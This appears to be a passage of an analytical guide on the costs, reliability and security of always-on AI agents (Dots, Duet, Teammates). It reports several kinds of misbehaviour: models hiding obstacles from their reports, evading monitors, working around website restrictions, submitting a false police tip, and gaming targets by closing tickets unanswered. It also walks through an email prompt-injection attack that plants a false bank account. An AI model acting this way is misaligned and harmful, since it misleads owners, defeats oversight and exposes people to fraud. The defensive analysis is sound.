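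Running sub-agents in parallel saves time but can use more credits, because a single agent trying the same approaches in turn can stop once a result is good enough. In the slow web page example, three sub-agents each tried a different way to reduce a load time of 2.4 seconds. If each attempt uses 400 credits, the three use 1,200, or about $24 at 2 cents per credit. A single agent would have reached 1.5 seconds on the second attempt. If the owner only needed a load time below 2 seconds, the agent could have stopped there, after using 800 credits ($16). The extra spending is worth it when customers are waiting, but not when the job can run overnight.

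Sub-agents can also reduce usage in some jobs, because each one reads only the material for its own part. An owner would have to try a job with and without them to see which costs less.

**Large files.** OpenAI's new allowance counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. A 300-page contract at 500 words a page comes to about 200,000 tokens. If a dot read the whole contract for each of ten questions, it would process 2 million tokens. If it read the contract once and then used 5,000 tokens of notes for each question, it would process 250,000. The real gap may be smaller, because providers can charge less for text a model has recently processed. The notes might leave out the clause that matters, so rereading the contract makes sense for questions about exact wording.

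### What published rates and recent changes add

The best published figures on the cost of a working agent are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code is a separate product from Duet, and the business customers in these figures pay per token instead of a flat fee. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts their average cost at about $13 per developer per day of use, or $150 to $250 a month. The cost stays below $30 a day for 90% of users. Anthropic also warns that costs vary widely, for reasons that include automation and running several copies at once.

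An always-on agent that used $13 worth of tokens every day would cost $390 over a 30-day month at those rates, almost 20 times the price of Claude Pro. Duet's work is probably lighter than a programmer's on most days, and a subscription may provide tokens at a lower price. Even so, a $20 plan probably won't cover an agent that builds dashboards and web apps all day. The subscriber would reach the limit and have to wait or upgrade, rather than get a bill for $390.

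A plan can also come to cover less work while its price stays the same. In November OpenAI corrected a mistake in how it counted GPT-6.2 usage, and as a result subscribers could reach their limits up to 40% faster, according to *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026). At that rate, an allowance that had lasted seven days would last five.

Pro 100 cost $100 a month throughout these changes. Suppose a subscriber's whole allowance in early October covered 200 ChatGPT Work tasks a month, at 50 cents each. Doubling the limits would have cut this to 25 cents, and moving the same tasks to GPT-6.2 would then have raised it to 35 cents if the correction applied in full. Dots had separate limits during this period, so it's unclear how much either change affected them.

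Owners can measure the cost of their own tasks more accurately than they can estimate it. OpenAI and Perplexity both show how much of the allowance remains, so an owner can note the figure before and after an ordinary week and divide the amount used by the number of results good enough to keep. Counting every result would understate the cost. If the owner throws away a third of an agent's drafts, each usable one costs 50% more than the average across all drafts.

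## What tests and incidents show about reliability and security (September to December 2026)

Most published tests of the three agents describe someone's first few days with them. They show what the agents can do and which faults appear quickly, but none includes a count of successes and failures.

### Hands-on tests of Dots

The publication Every had early access to a dot. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes using one for several days to sort his email and Slack messages and manage other ChatGPT threads. While he was rescheduling a flight, the dot warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request in Slack that he hadn't read. This is good proactive work, because the dot connected information from two places without being asked.

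Shipper also had "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages." A lost instruction means the work never starts, and an owner who doesn't get an alert may assume all is well. The dot often failed to connect to ChatGPT's built-in browser, and he and the dot got confused about whether it should work there, on its own computer or in a separate thread. The dot became his main way of using ChatGPT, but he advised most people to wait a week or two.

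Voorhees (2026) describes a better experience with permissions in *OpenAI's Dots*, written about the first days after launch. His dot started with access only to its own computer and asked for other tools as tasks required them, at a pace that felt natural to him. His account may differ from Shipper's because OpenAI had fixed some faults by then, or because Shipper meant permissions that failed rather than too many requests.

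Most of the limits Voorhees found were in the design. A dot can connect to only one Mac at a time, and the ChatGPT app has to be open on that Mac. He works on one Mac and runs scripts on two others, so he had to connect to the right machine and authorize the dot there before it could update a script. He also couldn't search the dot's thread, which soon grew long. Moving large projects into separate Codex threads, with the dot managing them, worked reliably the couple of times he tried it.

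Later accounts are less specific about faults. Karo (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners*, finds dots easy for newcomers but objects that they hide their reasoning, which could hinder learning. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, spent a few days in December using one in a small business to track unanswered emails and undecided proposals. His business partner was immediately enthusiastic, but Hoeijmakers was still working out what the dot added. He also worries that what an agent learns about its owner could make it hard to switch to another company's product, though his trial was too short to test this.

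### Hands-on tests of Duet and Teammates

Few people could test Duet in its first weeks. In *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own*, Vonk (2026) describes having no access in the Netherlands and starting to build a substitute from scheduled tasks in Claude.

The most detailed user account is fig.blue's *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (2026), which a developer published eight days after the preview opened. He had tried Muse, a dot and another assistant, NanoClaw, and Duet was the first he found more useful than tedious. It answered quickly even when it had background work to do, and it was already replacing most of his other AI tools.

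He particularly liked Duet's channels, which are separate threads for different topics that Duet can create and organize itself. He could give each channel access to only the code it needed, so work on one project couldn't affect another. Duet also never asked for his passwords.

He had less control over the work because some threads ran without being visible and the code access he had granted sometimes failed to attach. The invisible threads are more worrying, because Duet's users already can't watch its browser. He still preferred a dot for spoken conversation.

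Teammates have had even less outside testing. One obstacle is the price of $200 a month or $2,000 a year, according to Begeek's *Perplexity veut vous offrir une équipe de collaborateurs IA avec « Teammates »* (2026). Sugue adds that Teammates are a research preview for individual Max subscribers and that Perplexity's two enterprise plans don't include them by default.

Karo (2026), in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, reviews Computer, the system underneath Teammates, after nine months of near-daily use. Karo gives Computer 9 out of 10 for turning research into a finished document and 7 for recurring work, and comments that "Automations and Teammates work, but runs need checking." Teammates had been available for only about a week, so almost all of Karo's experience was with Computer.

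No one seems to have tested all three agents on the same work. The developer behind fig.blue came closest when he compared Duet with a dot and Muse, but he set no common tasks and didn't try Teammates. A fair test could give each agent a copy of the same inbox with planted deadlines. The tester would then count the deadlines each agent caught, its false alarms and the minutes a person spent supervising it.

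Such a test would also need far more tasks than a reviewer gets through in a few days. An agent with a true error rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 tasks without an error, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 similar tasks without an error.

### Indirect evidence from the underlying models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published findings about their underlying models. These are only indirect evidence about the agents, because each product adds its own memory, tools and checks, and may use a different model from the one tested.

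**Reporting of problems.** OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Such omissions are a particular problem for work done overnight. Suppose an owner asks an agent to compare five suppliers, and the agent can't open one of the price lists. If it uses a price from an old web page without saying so, the morning report will look complete, and the owner may choose a supplier based on last year's price.

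OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. It isn't clear whether dots have the same instructions or run on the new model. An owner of any of the three agents can easily add a line such as "End every report with a list of anything you couldn't open or check."

Test results may also slightly overstate how well the models behave. According to the models' system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

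**Actions on real websites.** Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on live websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

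In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

Haiku 4.5 is a different model from the one in Duet, and the incidents happened in evaluations and internal use, not in customers' accounts. Still, Duet's advertised work includes filling in a county permit form, and its user can't see the browser. If the form rejected an answer, an assistant that worked around the restriction instead of asking the user what to do might enter something false to get to the next page. For official forms, users should ask for a copy of every answer before Duet submits anything. The delay in Philadelphia is also a warning for customers such as café owners, who don't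 have specialists looking for such mistakes as Anthropic does.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Outside testers don't seem to have published a success rate for prompt injection against Dots, Duet or Teammates, so there is no good basis for ranking the three on this risk. Security firms have run test attacks on Duet for Anthropic and on the texting service for OpenAI, but no success rate from either set of tests seems to be public.

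A rate for the model alone would help, but it could overstate the product's risk, because auto-review or a classifier might stop an action after the model has followed a hidden instruction. It could also understate the risk, because a laboratory test may not include months of stored memory or 20 connected apps. The rate also depends on whether testers count every instruction the model follows or only those that end in harm, and on whether the attacker can try again after a failure.

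Even a low success rate per attempt can add up for an agent that reads email every day. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The figures below are illustrative and assume independent attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
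| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

Assuming independence is generous in one respect, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on thousands of people. An owner doesn't know p but, whatever its value, can reduce the risk by limiting which websites and inboxes the agent reads, which lowers n.

Some attacks work without manipulating the model. Willison (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker run code inside ChatGPT through a shared link. If a signed-in user opened the link, the code could send out their private data or act in their name. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison thought a bit low for such a serious flaw.

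The flaw was in ChatGPT generally, and Willison doesn't tie it to Dots. But a dot is part of a ChatGPT account, so a break-in could be worse if the account is also connected to an inbox and a payment card. Even a dot that resisted every hidden instruction wouldn't have prevented this attack.

### One attack, from an email to a payment

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) points out that an always-on agent works across many sessions, so the harmful text in an attack may come weeks before the harmful action.

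Suppose a café owner buys milk from the same dairy every month. An attacker poses as the dairy and emails her to say it has changed banks. The email contains hidden instructions for her agent to record the new account as confirmed. The agent reads the email during a routine check and saves a note with the new account number. Nobody has a reason to check what the agent did, because it hasn't sent a message or spent any money.

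Three weeks later the real dairy sends its usual invoice for $1,840. The agent retrieves its note about the dairy, finds a "confirmed" account and prepares the payment. The invoice and amount are genuine, but the account number from the agent's memory is false.

A good assistant is supposed to pass such news on. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) gives the example of a vendor's email with a new renewal date, which has to reach the people who act on it. Ignoring every change a supplier announced would protect an agent from this attack but leave it of little use to them.

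The published safeguards are strongest at the end of this sequence.

| Stage | Dots | Duet | Teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the email | Protections that OpenAI says are incomplete | Defenses from Anthropic's browser research | Any resistance the chosen model has |
| Saving the false note | The owner might notice it in stored memory | The user might notice it in Claude's memory list | No clear check |
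| Making the payment | Auto-review and the owner's approval of purchases | Classifier and the user's approval | The owner's rule about payments, if there is one |

A dot could save the false note even during read-only research, and auto-review may not check a private note at all.

The last check, the owner's approval, may also fail. If the request reads "Pay the dairy $1,840?", she sees a supplier she knows and the amount she expected, and she approves it. Adding "to an account first used today" would give her a reason to call the dairy, and she should use a number she already had because the attacker's email may include a false one. A second model could also catch the change if it can compare the account with last month's payment.

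Access limits help less here than they would against an attack on code. fig.blue found that Duet can restrict a code repository to one channel, but according to Vonk the channels share memory. A false note saved in a channel about suppliers could therefore turn up in one about accounts. Notes may even move between companies, since Karo reports that Perplexity Computer and dots can hand tasks to each other. The second agent may get the account number without the email it came from.

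Providers could make the attack harder by storing the source with each memory. A memory that reads "An email on November 3 gave a new account number, not confirmed" is much safer than one that reads "The dairy's account has changed." Until providers do this, owners can keep bank details out of the agent's memory and take them from their accounting program every time.

### How cheating could spread between Teammates

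Bad practices, as well as false information, could spread through a group of agents. One agent may find a way to get credit for a task without doing it as intended, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes, and others may copy it.

Perplexity's Teammates exchange messages and share a project's memory, which could allow this kind of spread. Begeek reports that they also divide up tasks and supervise one another. Suppose a support Teammate has to close 50 tickets a day and starts closing some without an answer. If the daily report presents the total as a success, a second Teammate that reads it sees that the shortcut was accepted.

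No one seems to have tested how often Teammates would copy such a shortcut. Much of their work, such as preparing meeting notes, has no score to manipulate. A Teammate may also see only a colleague's finished result, not the steps that produced it. The risk is probably highest for jobs with a numerical target, such as closed tickets, passed tests or page speed.

By the time an owner catches a Teammate closing tickets without answering them, another Teammate may already have copied the shortcut. Besides telling the first one to stop, the owner should check the other Teammates' work and, if possible, remove any record of the episode from the project's files.

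A Teammate that checks the others could work in a separate project, where it sees their results but not their conversations. It would know less about the job, so it would need a clear written standard to check against. Checks that don't depend on the agents are better still. For example, a customer's reply shows whether support answered the question, regardless of how many tickets the agents report as closed.

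### What approval prompts catch and what they cost

The simplest protection against all these failures is to require the owner's approval before the agent acts. Approval works best when the owner has information the software lacks, for instance that a client is in mourning and shouldn't get a payment reminder this week.

People are much worse than an automated classifier at spotting harmful actions in a long series of requests. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode found 89% of harmful actions in its tests, while people found 13.6%, according to a Japanese blogger's summary of an article about the tool. Duet also uses the auto mode classifier, so this is probably the closest available measurement for any of the three products, but it is second-hand and comes from programming rather than office work. The human figure would also depend heavily on how long people had to look.

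If those rates held for 1,000 harmful actions, the classifier would miss 110 and people would miss 864. If their mistakes were also independent, 95 of the actions would get past both. Adding a person to the classifier would then catch only 15 more harmful actions, and that person would have to answer every prompt.

In practice, the owner knows things the classifier doesn't and so makes different mistakes, which means she should add more than that for payments and messages to people she knows. She probably adds least where she can't judge the request, such as a technical change to a web page. The blogger says of the 11% the classifier misses that some of the worst programming mistakes do their damage slowly. A detection rate also doesn't measure how often the classifier interrupts harmless work with false alarms.

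Approval prompts take up the owner's time even when nothing is wrong. If an agent asks 40 questions a day and each takes 15 seconds, she spends 10 minutes answering them, plus the time it takes to get back to other work. After 39 harmless requests, she may well approve the 40th without reading it. An agent that has to wait overnight for her answer also loses hours of work.

To estimate roughly when a prompt is worth its cost, suppose the owner's time is worth $50 an hour and 1% of the agent's proposed actions are wrong.

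| How the owner checks | Cost of her time | Share of wrong actions she catches | Worth asking if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-second glance | $0.42 | 13.6% | About $310 |
| Two minutes of careful reading | $1.67 | 70% | About $240 |

The threshold is the cost of her time divided by the chance that a check catches a mistake. For the glance, that is $0.42 / (0.01 × 0.136), or about $310. The 13.6% comes from the Claude Code figure and the 70% is a guess, so the exact thresholds matter less than the comparison. Careful reading takes four times as long, but here it pays off for smaller mistakes than a glance does. Nobody can read 40 prompts a day that carefully, so five careful checks protect an owner more than 40 quick ones.

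It also helps to separate permission to use a tool from permission to take an action. The requests Voorhees found natural were for access to tools, and they came up when a task needed them. A person can easily decide whether an agent should be able to read a calendar. Once the agent has that access, it can read the calendar without asking again, but it might need to ask before inviting someone outside the company.

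Owners could start by requiring approval for anything that spends money, contacts another person or can't be undone. After a few weeks, they can look at which requests they changed or refused. If an owner has approved 60 calendar entries and corrected none, she can probably let the agent add them without asking. Payments to a new bank account should always need her approval, even for a supplier the agent has paid 60 times.
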